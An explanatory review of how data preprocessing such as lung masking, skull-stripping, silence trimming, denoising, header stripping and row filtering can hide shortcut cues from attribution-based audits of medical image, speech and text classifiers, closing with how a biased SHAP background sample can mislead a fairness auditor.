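
s = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Suppose every pixel xᵢ is 1 inside the software's outline of the lungs and 0 outside, and a model's score s is the sum of the pixels, which is the area of the mask. Gradient × input then gives each pixel xᵢ · ∂s/∂xᵢ = xᵢ, so the heatmap covers the lungs exactly, even though the model measures only the size of the outlined area and uses nothing about the lung tissue. Other attribution methods do not always give blanked pixels a score of 0, and one of Teixeira and colleagues' masked networks did place some importance outside the lungs when it identified pneumonia.

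### X-rays without lungs

Researchers can also blank the lungs and keep the rest of the image. If a model still performs well, it must be using something outside the lungs. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from the Spanish PadChest collection and five conditions: pneumonia, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, and two kinds of lung collapse. They trained one set of networks on full images and four other sets on masked versions. Two versions kept only the lungs, either along their exact outline or with the rectangle around them. The other two removed those regions and kept everything else.

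The networks trained on full images were tested on both scans without lungs and scans showing only the lungs, and they did better on the scans without lungs for all five conditions. When the scans showed only the lungs, cropped to their exact outline, the networks' AUROC was near or below chance (0.5) for three of the conditions.

Such a network would therefore perform poorly if an auditor gave it only the lungs, but the auditor could not tell whether it failed because a shortcut was missing or because it had never received a mostly black image. The researchers then gradually enlarged the masks. Performance on the lung-only images came close to that on full images only when they included a wide band of surrounding tissue. When the researchers gradually enlarged the blank region instead, the biggest drop for most conditions came only after most of the image was gone. They suspect that the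 networks used features near the lungs and sometimes at the border of the image.

Some of what remains around the lungs is medically relevant. A mask that follows the lungs leaves the heart visible, and fluid may collect just outside the outline. The mask also leaves a hole that shows the size and shape of the lungs, so the researchers included the rectangular masks to remove this information. Networks trained and tested with the whole rectangle blanked still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the beam direction.

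Sourget and colleagues also asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read a sample of the masked scans. The resident found two of the 35 instances of the five conditions in the images without lungs. Ordinary signs of disease are therefore unlikely to explain the networks' scores, though a network may detect real signs that a doctor cannot.

### The glaucoma test that gave no warning

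The same study applied its masks to Chákṣu, a dataset of 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye from three cameras. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly by comparing the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, with the cup, the hollow at the disc's centre. The size of the disc alone does not indicate glaucoma.

This time the results were as one would hope. Networks trained and tested on full images had an AUC of 0.68, and those given only the disc reached 0.78. The AUC was 0.58 without the disc and 0.44 with the whole rectangle around it blanked. An auditor who compared only these numbers would conclude that the networks used little besides the disc.

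The researchers then changed the mask size in one class at a time. When they slightly enlarged the visible window in only the glaucoma images, the AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0. The networks had evidently learned to treat a larger window as a sign of disease. Attribution maps could not have exposed this, because they would highlight the disc whether a network measured it or compared it with the cup.

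This is direct evidence about the masked networks but weaker evidence about the networks trained on full images, which never received a window surrounded by black. Those networks might also use the size of the disc, but testing that would require changing the disc itself.

### Training heatmaps to stay in the lungs

Some researchers leave the image alone and try to change where the model's heatmap falls. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, aim to reduce what they call framing sensitivity, the tendency of a prediction to change when the surroundings change and the medical evidence does not. They use class activation mapping, which computes the heatmap for a class as

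H(u,v) = Σ F(u,v,c) · w(c)

where F(u,v,c) is the activation of channel c at position (u,v) in the last convolutional layer, w(c) is that channel's weight for the class, and the sum runs over all channels. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these heatmaps from lung masks. The classifier trains on the sum of its ordinary classification loss and half of an adversarial loss, which is low when the discriminator takes its heatmaps for masks. Users need no masks once training is over.

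The share of the heatmap that fell outside the lungs dropped from 32.5 to 27.0 per cent in DenseNet-121, a common image network, while the F1 score rose from 0.898 to 0.926. Both measures improved in all nine architectures tested.

These results do not show that the predictions depend less on the surroundings. The paper's introduction describes a test that alters the background and keeps the lungs, but the reported results cover only the heatmaps, the classification scores and how often small rotations changed a prediction. A heatmap can also move without any change in the information the model uses. Each activation in the last layer depends on a large part of the image, so information from a marker in the corner can reach a position over the lungs. Training rewards the network for where the heatmap appears, and the network could get that reward by moving the marker's information to those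 positions and still using it.

Batchuluun and colleagues may also have created a cue when they balanced their data. They wanted 5,000 images in each of four classes, but had only 3,616 scans of COVID-19 and 1,345 of viral pneumonia. They filled these two classes with copies that they had flipped, rotated by 20 degrees, brightened or darkened, or blurred. The other two classes needed no copies. A strongly tilted scan was therefore a sign of COVID-19 or viral pneumonia, and nearly three quarters of the viral pneumonia images were altered copies. Because the researchers balanced the data before splitting it, the test images contained the same cue. Nobody tested whether the networks used it. Tilt and blur are visible inside the lungs, so a heatmap confined to the lungs would not rule out that they did.

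### Brain outlines left by skull-stripping

Masking is routine in brain imaging. Skull-stripping software finds the brain in an MRI scan and turns the skull, eyes and skin black, which creates a sharp edge around the brain. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) investigated whether networks use that edge. They took 990 scans of people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 of healthy people from ADNI, a large research collection, and matched the two groups by age and sex.

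They prepared eight versions of the scans, four with the skull and four without. In each set of four, one version kept the grey levels and the other three were pure black and white, each with a different brightness threshold for white. The lowest threshold kept most of the tissue, so with the skull removed it left little more than a silhouette of the brain. The researchers trained up to 30 networks on each version, then tested them on Austrian scans prepared the same way. The table gives the average AUC.

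| Version of the scan | Skull kept, ADNI | Skull kept, Austria | Skull removed, ADNI | Skull removed, Austria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey levels | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Black and white, low threshold | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Black and white, high threshold | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

On the ADNI scans, removing the skull raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.82. Most of this gain remained when the researchers also removed the grey levels with a low threshold, so the networks could do nearly as well from a silhouette as from the skull-stripped grey scan. With the skull in place, the same threshold gave an AUC of only 0.63. Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation were concentrated along the edge of the brain. The silhouette networks' heatmaps resembled those of the networks trained on skull-stripped grey scans,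 with a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for the networks trained on grey scans with the skull.

The comparison between versions relies on separately trained networks, but the drop in the Austrian results occurred with the networks unchanged. On the Austrian data, the advantage of skull-stripping almost disappeared, and the silhouette networks did little better than chance. Tinauer and colleagues found that the stripped Austrian brains differed systematically in volume from the stripped ADNI brains, although the volumes were similar before stripping. They think this difference may explain much of the drop, but the Austrian patients and healthy controls came from separate studies, so other differences could also have contributed.

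Whether the outline counts as a shortcut is debatable. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors use brain volume in diagnosis. A network that measures the outline is therefore using a real sign of the disease, mixed with effects of the software that drew it. The heatmap cannot separate the two, so someone who saw it highlight the rim of the brain might reasonably think the network had detected a thinning cortex.

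### Lesions in the middle and marks on the screen

Cropping can also turn an object's position into a cue. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, studied networks that mark which pixels of a skin photograph belong to a lesion. In the widely used ISIC collection, the lesion is nearly always near the middle of the image. The networks pad each image with zeros because a convolution computes each output from a pixel and its neighbours, and border pixels lack some neighbours.

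For example, a filter that averages three pixels in a row gives (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 = 0.9 in the middle of an image of even skin with a brightness of 0.9. At the border, one of the three values is a padded zero, so the result is (0 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 = 0.6. Further layers carry this difference inwards. Since pixels near the border almost never belong to a lesion in the training images, the network can learn to label everything with this activation pattern as background.

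The researchers trained a standard segmentation network on the original ISIC images, then tested it without retraining on random quarters of the photographs, in which lesions often touch the border. Its accuracy fell with distance from the centre, and it marked hardly any border pixels as lesion. Quartering also magnifies the lesions, which may account for some of the errors but would not easily explain why they increased towards the edge. A second network, trained on quarters, did not have this problem. Lesions are centred in the usual ISIC test images, as they are in the training images, so an audit that used the test images would miss the problem.

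In the study's other case, the stored images contained a cue that was missing in use. When sonographers examine a pregnancy by ultrasound, they freeze the picture, then add text and calipers, the small crosses that mark the ends of a measurement. Researchers usually train on these annotated pictures, but a network that outlines organs during the live scan has to work before the marks appear. Lin and colleagues trained a network on a collection of 3,775 annotated images. They measured its accuracy with the Dice coefficient,

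Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where A is the region the network marked and B is the region a doctor marked. It is 100 per cent when the two coincide. When the researchers painted over the text and calipers in the test images, the average Dice coefficient fell from 77.0 to 70.9 per cent for the fetal head and from 76.3 to 71.8 for the cervix.

Painting over the marks could have disturbed the network, but recordings of 110 real examinations provide a cleaner test. The researchers ran the same trained network on each frozen picture before and after the sonographer added the marks. The two outputs should have been identical, but their average overlap was only 89.1 per cent for the head and 82.4 per cent for the cervix. For a network trained on pictures without marks, the overlap was 98.4 and 97.0 per cent. An audit on annotated images would therefore have overstated how well the first network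 worked during a live scan.

### Resizing, contrast and file formats

Re-encoding an image mainly removes fine detail. Shrinking a scan averages neighbouring pixels, and converting it to an 8-bit file leaves 256 grey levels, fewer than medical scanners usually record. Text and large objects mostly survive, as do differences in overall contrast and sharpness. The resizing method, or whatever fills the empty part of the frame, can also add new cues, such as the blue borders around the aeroplanes.

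Contrast and sharpness vary with the scanner, its settings and the manufacturer's software. These differences are particularly hard to remove because they affect every pixel, including those inside the lungs. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) suggests that they may be why shortcuts remain in datasets that show only segmented lungs. The paper presents a way to check a dataset for such cues before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it.

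The researchers randomly split 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two halves, changed either the contrast or the sharpness in one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Because none of the scans showed disease, the network could learn only the change. They then tested it on COVID-19 scans from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital group, where positive and negative scans came from the same hospitals and months. The network could hardly separate the two classes, as expected if neither cue was present. When the researchers added the cue to one class, the network separated them perfectly.

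They then ran these detectors on other collections. In COVIDx, a popular public dataset, the sharpness detector separated positive from negative scans with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast detector with an AUC of 0.81. In three collections assembled by medical institutions, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. All of these scans had first been shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, which did not remove the differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx.

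The detectors reveal a property of the data, but a diagnostic model trained on the same data might ignore it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained two COVID-19 classifiers. The one trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on test scans from the same dataset, but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the three medical collections. The one trained on the Henry Ford scans had an AUC of 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere. These results would be expected if the first classifier had used contrast or sharpness, though COVIDx may contain other shortcuts too.

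The same method exposed a difference in contrast between real and artificial X-rays. On 1,000 real scans and 943 made by an image generator, the contrast detector had an AUC of 0.05, which means it separated the two groups almost perfectly but with the labels reversed. The artificial scans looked convincing to the eye, but a network trained to recognise them could succeed by measuring contrast. It might then fail on scans from another generator if their contrast was different.

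File formats can create a similar cue in datasets for detecting generated photographs. Cameras usually save pictures as JPEG files, which compress blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and leave faint traces at the block edges. Image generators often save theirs as PNG files, which preserve every pixel exactly. If a dataset keeps this difference, a detector can label any picture with JPEG traces as real. Converting the whole dataset to PNG would not remove the traces, because they are already in the photographs' pixels. Compressing every picture as a JPEG only for the audit would add traces to the generated ones, so an attribution map could no longer show how the detector treats the PNG files it receives in use.

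## Trimming, denoising and normalising sound recordings

A digital sound recording is a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second. In a recording of speech, each number is y = s + n, where s comes from the voice and n from everything else. When the speaker pauses, s is 0 and only n remains. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, point out that such silence consists of small non-zero values, which carry faint background noise and traces of the microphone. The room adds echo, and the recording protocol determines how long the recorder runs before anyone speaks. If a clinic records patients in one room and healthy volunteers in another, the pauses alone can reveal the diagnosis. According to *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* (2024), such differences between patients and controls are common in Alzheimer's research.

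### What each step deletes

Voice activity detection divides a recording into frames of around 10 milliseconds and estimates whether each one contains speech. Researchers usually keep the speech frames and discard the rest. This removes breaths, background noise in the pauses, and information about how long the pauses were and where they occurred, but it leaves the background noise during speech. Silence trimming removes sound quieter than a set level, but only from the start and end of the recording.

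Spectral gating is a way of reducing steady noise such as hum or hiss. The software splits the recording into short time windows and frequency bands, then estimates a noise threshold θ for each band. In its simplest form, it multiplies the sound Y(t,f) at time t and frequency f by

M(t,f) = 1 if |Y(t,f)| > θ(f), and 0 otherwise

Suppose a ventilator hums at a strength of 3 in one frequency band, and the gate's threshold for that band is 4. The gate removes the hum during pauses. When a much louder voice enters the band, the total passes the threshold and the gate lets the hum through with the voice. Noise removal can also delete speech. *Linguistic Features Extracted by GPT-4 Improve Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2024) reports that denoising left several files in ADReSS, a widely used dataset, with little or no intelligible voice.

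Loudness normalisation multiplies the whole recording by one number to bring its level to a target L. The root-mean-square (RMS) version computes

y′ = y · L / √(mean of y²)

*Dementia classification from spontaneous speech using wrapper-based feature selection* (2025) normalised loudness to a broadcasting standard to reduce differences caused by factors such as microphone placement. Normalisation removes differences in overall level but preserves each recording's ratio of voice to noise, because it multiplies both by the same amount. Suppose two people speak equally loudly, but one sits further from the microphone, so their recorded voices have strengths of 0.2 and 0.1. The equipment adds hiss of 0.01 to both recordings. Doubling the second recording makes the voices equal but raises its hiss to 0.02, so the difference in seating can now be detected from the pauses instead of the loudness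 of the speech.

### Alzheimer's disease detected from silence

The Pitt corpus is the largest public collection of recordings for Alzheimer's detection. In it, patients and healthy controls describe the same drawing to an interviewer. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on different parts of these recordings. Each classifier was built on wav2vec 2.0, a network pretrained on unlabelled speech. Accuracy was 97.2 per cent on the full recordings, 90.3 per cent on the participants' speech alone, and 98.9 per cent on the pauses alone, joined end to end. On the pauses from a Mandarin dataset with the same task, accuracy was 57.3 per cent, close to guessing.

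The result from the pauses shows that the Pitt data contain a cue to the diagnosis, but a classifier trained on full recordings can also use the voice and may not use that cue. *A Toolkit for Detecting Spurious Correlations in Speech Datasets* (Gauder, Riera and colleagues, 2026) offers software that tries to predict the label from the non-speech parts, and *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends a similar check. Both checks have the same limit.

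In their one test on a fixed model, Liu and colleagues took a classifier trained only on participants' speech and ran it on the interviewer's speech. It identified the participant's diagnosis 83.1 per cent of the time, compared with 64.1 per cent for the Mandarin equivalent. Interviewers may talk differently to patients, but the gap between the datasets suggests that the classifier was mostly using the recording conditions. It had learned from speech segments alone, so cutting out the pauses had evidently not removed the cue.

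Next, Liu and colleagues denoised the recordings with spectral gating, normalised their amplitude and trained new classifiers. Accuracy fell to 63.1 per cent on the pauses and 82 per cent on the full recordings. This suggests that the original classifiers had relied on background noise, though the comparison is between separately trained models. Nobody used denoised recordings to explain the original classifier that had reached 97.2 per cent accuracy. Doing so would have removed much of the noise that the classifier probably used.

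Denoised copies are now common, and it is often unclear which version a study used. In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) note that the Pitt corpus circulates in raw and denoised versions, and that its distributors never published the denoising method. The same is true of ADReSS and its successor ADReSSo, both made from Pitt recordings. A clinic using a model trained on the denoised data therefore cannot reproduce the denoising and has to drop that step. When Sun and colleagues tested several models on 56 raw recordings from another collection, the one trained on raw Pitt recordings did best. Using the same denoiser in training and testing helped the other models, but they still did worse.

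They also ran Kimi-Audio, a general audio-language model, on both versions of the Pitt recordings without training it. On the raw version, its F1 score was 0.67 for Alzheimer's and 0.66 for controls. On the denoised version, the scores were 0.73 and 0.45, because the model leaned towards diagnosing Alzheimer's. The model and the speakers were the same, so the denoising must have changed the predictions. Someone auditing the model on the denoised copies would have described behaviour that it does not show on raw recordings.

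### Silence in five clinical datasets

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, examined whether the Pitt corpus was an isolated case, using five other datasets. Four cover depression (DAIC-WOZ), Parkinson's disease (Neurovoz and MDVR-KCL) and dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech (TORGO). The fifth, UCLASS, contains only people who stutter, so the classifiers had to predict where each recording was made.

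The researchers trained classifiers on the full recordings, on the first second, and on the parts that a voice activity detector marked as non-speech. They did this with raw recordings and again after spectral gating. No speaker appeared in both the training and test data. The table gives the average F1 scores, weighted by class size, for classifiers that used wav2vec 2.0 features.

| Dataset | Speakers | First second, raw | Full, raw | Silence, raw | First second, denoised | Full, denoised | Silence, denoised |
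|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | 15 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| UCLASS | 128 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MDVR-KCL | 37 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Neurovoz | 112 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

In TORGO, silence scored 0.90 and the full recordings 0.87. Denoising lowered the score for silence to 0.71, as would be expected if background noise differed between people with and without dysarthria. The full recordings did no worse after denoising, perhaps because the voices were informative enough or because noise remained beneath the words. But TORGO has only 15 speakers, seven of them with dysarthria. The researchers held back about a fifth for testing, so these scores depend on about three people, and the difference between 0.90 and 0.87 means little. The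 detector's strict threshold may also have left some weak or slurred speech in the "silence".

UCLASS provides the clearest evidence that pauses can reveal which room a recording was made in. The DAIC-WOZ scores are less impressive than they look, because 209 of the 275 participants were not depressed and a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66. With ComParE, one of the two other feature sets, scores on the raw recordings were 0.66 or 0.67 in all three conditions.

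The MDVR-KCL results suggest the opposite. On raw recordings, the classifier scored 0.46 on silence and 0.74 on the full recordings, so it apparently needed the voice. With ComParE features, the gap was wider, at 0.52 against 0.87. After denoising, however, the ComParE score rose to 0.87 on silence and fell to 0.73 on the full recordings. The denoising may have created a cue, but with about seven people in the test set, chance could also explain the changes. In Neurovoz, where everyone was recorded with the same equipment in the same surroundings, the score on silence was 0.10 lower than on the full recordings with wav2vec features, but only 0.01 lower with ComParE.

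The first second is informative because it often precedes the speech. It contained no detected speech in 85 per cent of the TORGO recordings, but in only 10 per cent of those from Neurovoz. Jouaiti and Ma also trained classifiers on the first second and tested them on full recordings, using eGeMAPS, a set of 88 acoustic measurements. For depression, the score was 0.75, the same as when training on full recordings. For TORGO it fell from 0.82 to 0.73, although they call the results comparable.

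For TORGO, they then computed Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features. The most important eGeMAPS features concerned loudness, which depends on the microphone's position and settings as well as on the speaker. After RMS normalisation, the F1 score for full recordings was almost unchanged at 0.83, but the most important features were now variation in the first formant (a resonance of the vocal tract) and variation in a measure of the sound spectrum's shape. A classifier given only silence still scored 0.92 after normalisation, but someone who saw only the second set of Shapley values might conclude that the full-recording classifier had learned how people with dysarthria articulate.

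This comes close to showing that a preprocessing step hid a shortcut, but the two explanations appear to be of separately trained classifiers. The score for silence comes from a third classifier, and which features mattered varied a lot depending on whether the training data were silence, the first second or full recordings. Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that they have not identified the cues or shown that all of the performance comes from them.

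### Testing the trained detector

Research on detecting fake speech provides cleaner tests of cues in use. In the ASVspoof 2019 dataset, genuine recordings tended to begin and end with longer silences than artificial ones, because text-to-speech systems usually produce none. Müller and colleagues trained a small network on a single number, the duration of the opening silence. Its equal error rate was 15.1 per cent, where guessing gives 50. (This is the error rate at the setting where a detector rejects genuine recordings as often as it accepts fakes.)

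They then trained a detector on untrimmed recordings. Its error rate was 7.35 per cent on untrimmed test recordings and 35.32 per cent when they trimmed the silence from those recordings. The detector was the same in both tests, so the increase is direct evidence that it depended on the silence. In a separate experiment, they retrained another detector, RawNet2, on trimmed recordings, and its error rate rose from 3.6 to 15.5 per cent. This second increase is evidence about the data, not about the original detector.

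Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, found the same pattern in three other detectors. The error rate of one rose from 1.14 to 25.5 per cent when they removed silence from the test recordings, and was still 20.1 per cent after retraining. They also made heatmaps for a few recordings. With silence kept, those for two text-to-speech fakes highlighted the start of the recording, where genuine speech would have had silence. With silence trimmed, they highlighted low frequencies and leftover pauses, but these heatmaps came from the retrained detector. The study made no heatmaps for the original detector on trimmed recordings, so we can only infer that trimming would have hidden its shortcut from an auditor.

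Silence can also contain legitimate evidence that speech is artificial, since artificial speech may lack natural breathing or room noise. The organisers' review, *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), holds that a difference in the length of the silence should not count as a cue, but treats its contents as a separate question. Trimming deletes both the length and the contents, while replacing the silence with zeros deletes only the contents. Comparing the two edits on one detector would help to separate the effect of length from that of contents.

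Amiri, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity*, tested a cue they had planted themselves. They took clean recordings of four emotions and gave each emotion its own background, such as a kitchen or a park. They set the noise by its signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(P_speech / P_noise)

where P is average power. At 10 decibels, the speech has ten times the power of the noise. A classifier trained on these recordings reached 94.4 per cent accuracy on noisy test recordings, but 28.2 per cent on clean versions of the same speech, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

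Denoising did not solve the problem. When the researchers passed the noisy recordings through a neural denoiser before training and testing, accuracy was as high as 85.4 per cent, compared with 59.3 per cent for a classifier trained and tested on the clean speech. The extra accuracy must have come from noise the denoiser left behind or distortions it introduced. Adding the noise of all the other classes to every training recording worked better. With exact copies of the noise, accuracy at 10 decibels was about the same on noisy recordings (44.7 per cent) as on clean ones (45.8 per cent).

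A model can also be sensitive to noise that does not predict the label. In *Beyond Decodability*, Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026) trained Alzheimer's classifiers on ADReSSo, where the noise level did not differ significantly between patients and controls. They then froze the classifiers and added noise or echo to the recordings. In the most affected classifier, noise changed 51 per cent of the diagnoses and echo changed 8 per cent. That classifier used the first layer of a speech network, whereas the most accurate one used the twelfth. The added noise was also severe, lowering the signal-to-noise ratio to 20 decibels or less from an estimated average above 75, so some diagnoses may have changed because the noise drowned out the voice.

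That explanation does not work for the pauses, which contain no voice to drown out. In classifiers given only pauses, the mildest noise changed about as many diagnoses as the strongest, mostly from "Alzheimer's" to "healthy". Kopar and colleagues also added the average effect of noise directly to the network's activations, without changing the recordings. At the most sensitive layer, this changed 42 per cent of the diagnoses for full recordings, and subtracting the effect instead moved the classifier's score in the opposite direction. These tests show that the classifiers respond to noise, but do not establish that they learned it as a shortcut.

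### Explanations of recordings that keep the cue

As with the tag in the horse photographs, an explanation can locate a sound cue that is still in the recording. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) added coughs to all the "happy" clips in an emotion dataset, which raised the AUC for recognising "happy" from 0.761 to 0.943. To explain a prediction, they blanked random 100-millisecond segments in thousands of copies of the clip and trained a second model to estimate how much each segment mattered. These estimates separated the coughs from the rest of the clip with an AUC of 0.92. If an auditor had first run voice activity detection, it might have deleted any cough that fell in a pause, leaving no segment there to score.

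In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) applied this method to sounds that naturally occur together. They trained one classifier to recognise liquids using clips that also contained a woman speaking. Its recall, averaged over liquid and non-liquid clips, was 0.847 when the liquid test clips contained such speech and 0.579 when they did not. The two tests used different liquid clips, so the speech may not account for the whole drop. Three other classifiers, for applause, birds and cars, also did significantly worse without the accompanying sound.

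The researchers then kept only the most important tenth of each clip and had six audio-language models describe it. Another language model looked for recurring descriptions. For three of the four classifiers, the method identified the accompanying sound: laughter for applause, male speech for cars, and speaking for liquids. For birds, where the accompanying sound was wind, it produced only "continuous sound", so an auditor would have to listen to the clips to find out that the sound was wind.

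## Filtering and recoding text and tables

Researchers often prepare text for a study by deleting parts of it, such as e-mail headers, signatures or names. In a table, where each row is a record and each column is a field, they also leave out rows, merge categories and fill in empty cells. An explanation can give a field no importance even when the field is still in the table, so these steps aren't necessarily safer than cropping an image, even though anyone can read the words and column names that remain.

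### Header words in the newsgroup data

20 Newsgroups is a collection of about 18,000 messages from internet discussion groups on 20 topics. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it got 94 per cent of held-out messages right. They explained its predictions with LIME, a method they introduced in the same paper. LIME makes many copies of a message, deletes random words from each copy and records the classifier's output. It then fits a simple linear model g to those outputs by minimising

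Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where f(z) is the classifier's output for copy z, z′ lists which words the copy still contains, and π(z) gives more weight to copies that are close to the original. A word's weight in g is its attribution.

The words that influenced the classification of one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion or atheism. "Posting" comes from the message header. It appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a similar classifier, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) with 92.4 per cent accuracy. For one message, LIME gave "Posting" a score of 0.15, meaning that deleting the word would lower the predicted probability of atheism from 0.58 to about 0.43.

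LIME can only delete words that are in the text it receives, so if an auditor had stripped the headers first, LIME could not have scored "Posting", however much the classifier relied on that word.

Many people do strip the headers. The machine-learning library scikit-learn includes the dataset, with an option to remove headers, signatures and quoted replies. scikit-learn's guide *Real world datasets* reports the effect on a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word separately. Trained on full messages from four of the topics, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.882 on full test messages and 0.773 on stripped ones. After retraining on stripped messages, it scored 0.770.

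The fall from 0.882 to 0.773 is direct evidence about one fixed classifier. Some of the fall may not come from shortcuts, since quoted replies also contain words about the topic. But the guide lists several cues the classifier had picked up, including header lines, signs that the sender was at a university, and the names and addresses of people who were posting at the time.

Suppose this classifier is used on full messages but audited on stripped ones. In the audit, it would look mediocre and seem to rely mostly on words about the topic. The F1 score of 0.773 would be a reasonable guide to its performance on messages without headers, but the audit would not reveal that it could do much worse on messages whose headers point to the wrong topic. This is an inference from how LIME works, because neither Ribeiro and colleagues nor the scikit-learn developers explained a classifier trained on full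 messages by running it on stripped ones.

A second example, scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, comes close. It trains a linear classifier on the same four topics and ranks words by average effect, which is a word's classifier weight multiplied by its average frequency in the training messages. The top five words for atheism include "keith" and "caltech", from the e-mail address of a participant whom others had quoted. When the example strips the messages and retrains the classifier, both words drop out of the top five, and "religion" and "say" are among the replacements.

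The second list describes a new classifier. But an auditor could produce a similarly clean list for the original one by keeping its weights and calculating the word frequencies from stripped messages. The frequency of "caltech" would fall to almost 0, and so would its average effect, although its weight would be unchanged. In a linear classifier, the auditor could still find the cue by reading the weights, because each belongs to a named word.

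Stripping can also be incomplete. The scikit-learn developers warn that their filter uses simple rules that are far from perfect. Ribeiro and colleagues found that a classifier could still use the names of frequent posters after the headers were removed. An auditor who knew the headers were missing might wrongly assume that the text no longer identified anyone.

### How leaving out rows hides a column

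For tables, the most widely used attribution method is SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the fields of a record. The Shapley value of field i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where n is the number of fields and the sum runs over every set S of fields that leaves out i. In the common version of SHAP, v(S) is the model's average output when the fields in S keep the record's own values and all other fields take values from a set of comparison records, called the background. The difference in the last bracket is what field i adds to the fields in S. The fractions in front add up to 1, so φᵢ is a weighted average of what the field adds.

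For a linear model, f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, this becomes very simple. Adding field i to a set replaces its average contribution over the background, wᵢE[xᵢ], with its contribution in this record, wᵢxᵢ. The change is the same whatever else is in the set, so

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

Suppose a hospital's risk model adds 5 points if a patient arrived by ambulance. Then w = 5, and x is 1 for ambulance patients and 0 for everyone else. If 30 per cent of background patients arrived by ambulance, E[x] = 0.3 and an ambulance patient gets an attribution of 5 × (1 − 0.3) = 3.5. If a researcher studies only ambulance patients and takes the background from the same filtered table, E[x] = 1 and the attribution is 5 × (1 − 1) = 0 for every patient.

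The model and every patient's score are unchanged. The 3.5 points have moved into the background's average score, which the explanation uses as its starting point. The column is still in the table, but it no longer varies, and a Shapley value measures only how a record differs from the background. Gradient × input would still give the field 5 points because it doesn't compare the record with other patients.

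The filter does this damage by removing patients from the background. If the researcher explained only ambulance patients but kept all patients in the background, each would still get 3.5. The effect therefore depends on whether a study filters the records it explains, the background or both.

Researchers often filter rows to improve data quality, for example by keeping only patients with plenty of recorded data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined how this affects a sample, using the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Anaesthetists grade patients' general health before an operation, giving sicker patients a higher class. Patients in class 4 had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as those in class 1, so a rule that requires many results favours sicker patients. Any field that mainly separates sicker from healthier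 patients will vary less in the filtered table, and its Shapley values will tend to shrink. Rusanov and colleagues studied only the records, so the effect on Shapley values is inferred from the Shapley formula.

### Choosing comparison records to mislead an auditor

A company can also pick the background on purpose. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit in which a company's model gives one group better outcomes than another. The company argues that the model does not use the sensitive field, such as race or gender, and that the gap comes from other fields that differ between the groups.

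To check this, the auditor explains records from the disadvantaged group against a background from the favoured group and averages each field's Shapley values. These averages add up to the gap between the groups' mean outputs, so they show how much of it each field accounts for. For privacy reasons, the company provides only a sample from each group. It samples the disadvantaged group honestly but chooses which members of the favoured group to include.

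Every background record already has the same value for the sensitive field, and every explained record has the other value, so filtering out rows until the field stops varying would not work here. In a linear model, the field's attribution would be w(0 − 1) = −w whichever records the company picked. The attack works because, in more complex models, the effect of the sensitive field depends on the other fields.

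For example, suppose gender gets an attribution of −6 against half of the possible background records and −1 against the other half. A random sample would give an average of about −3.5. If the company draws nine-tenths of its sample from the second half, the average becomes 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.5.

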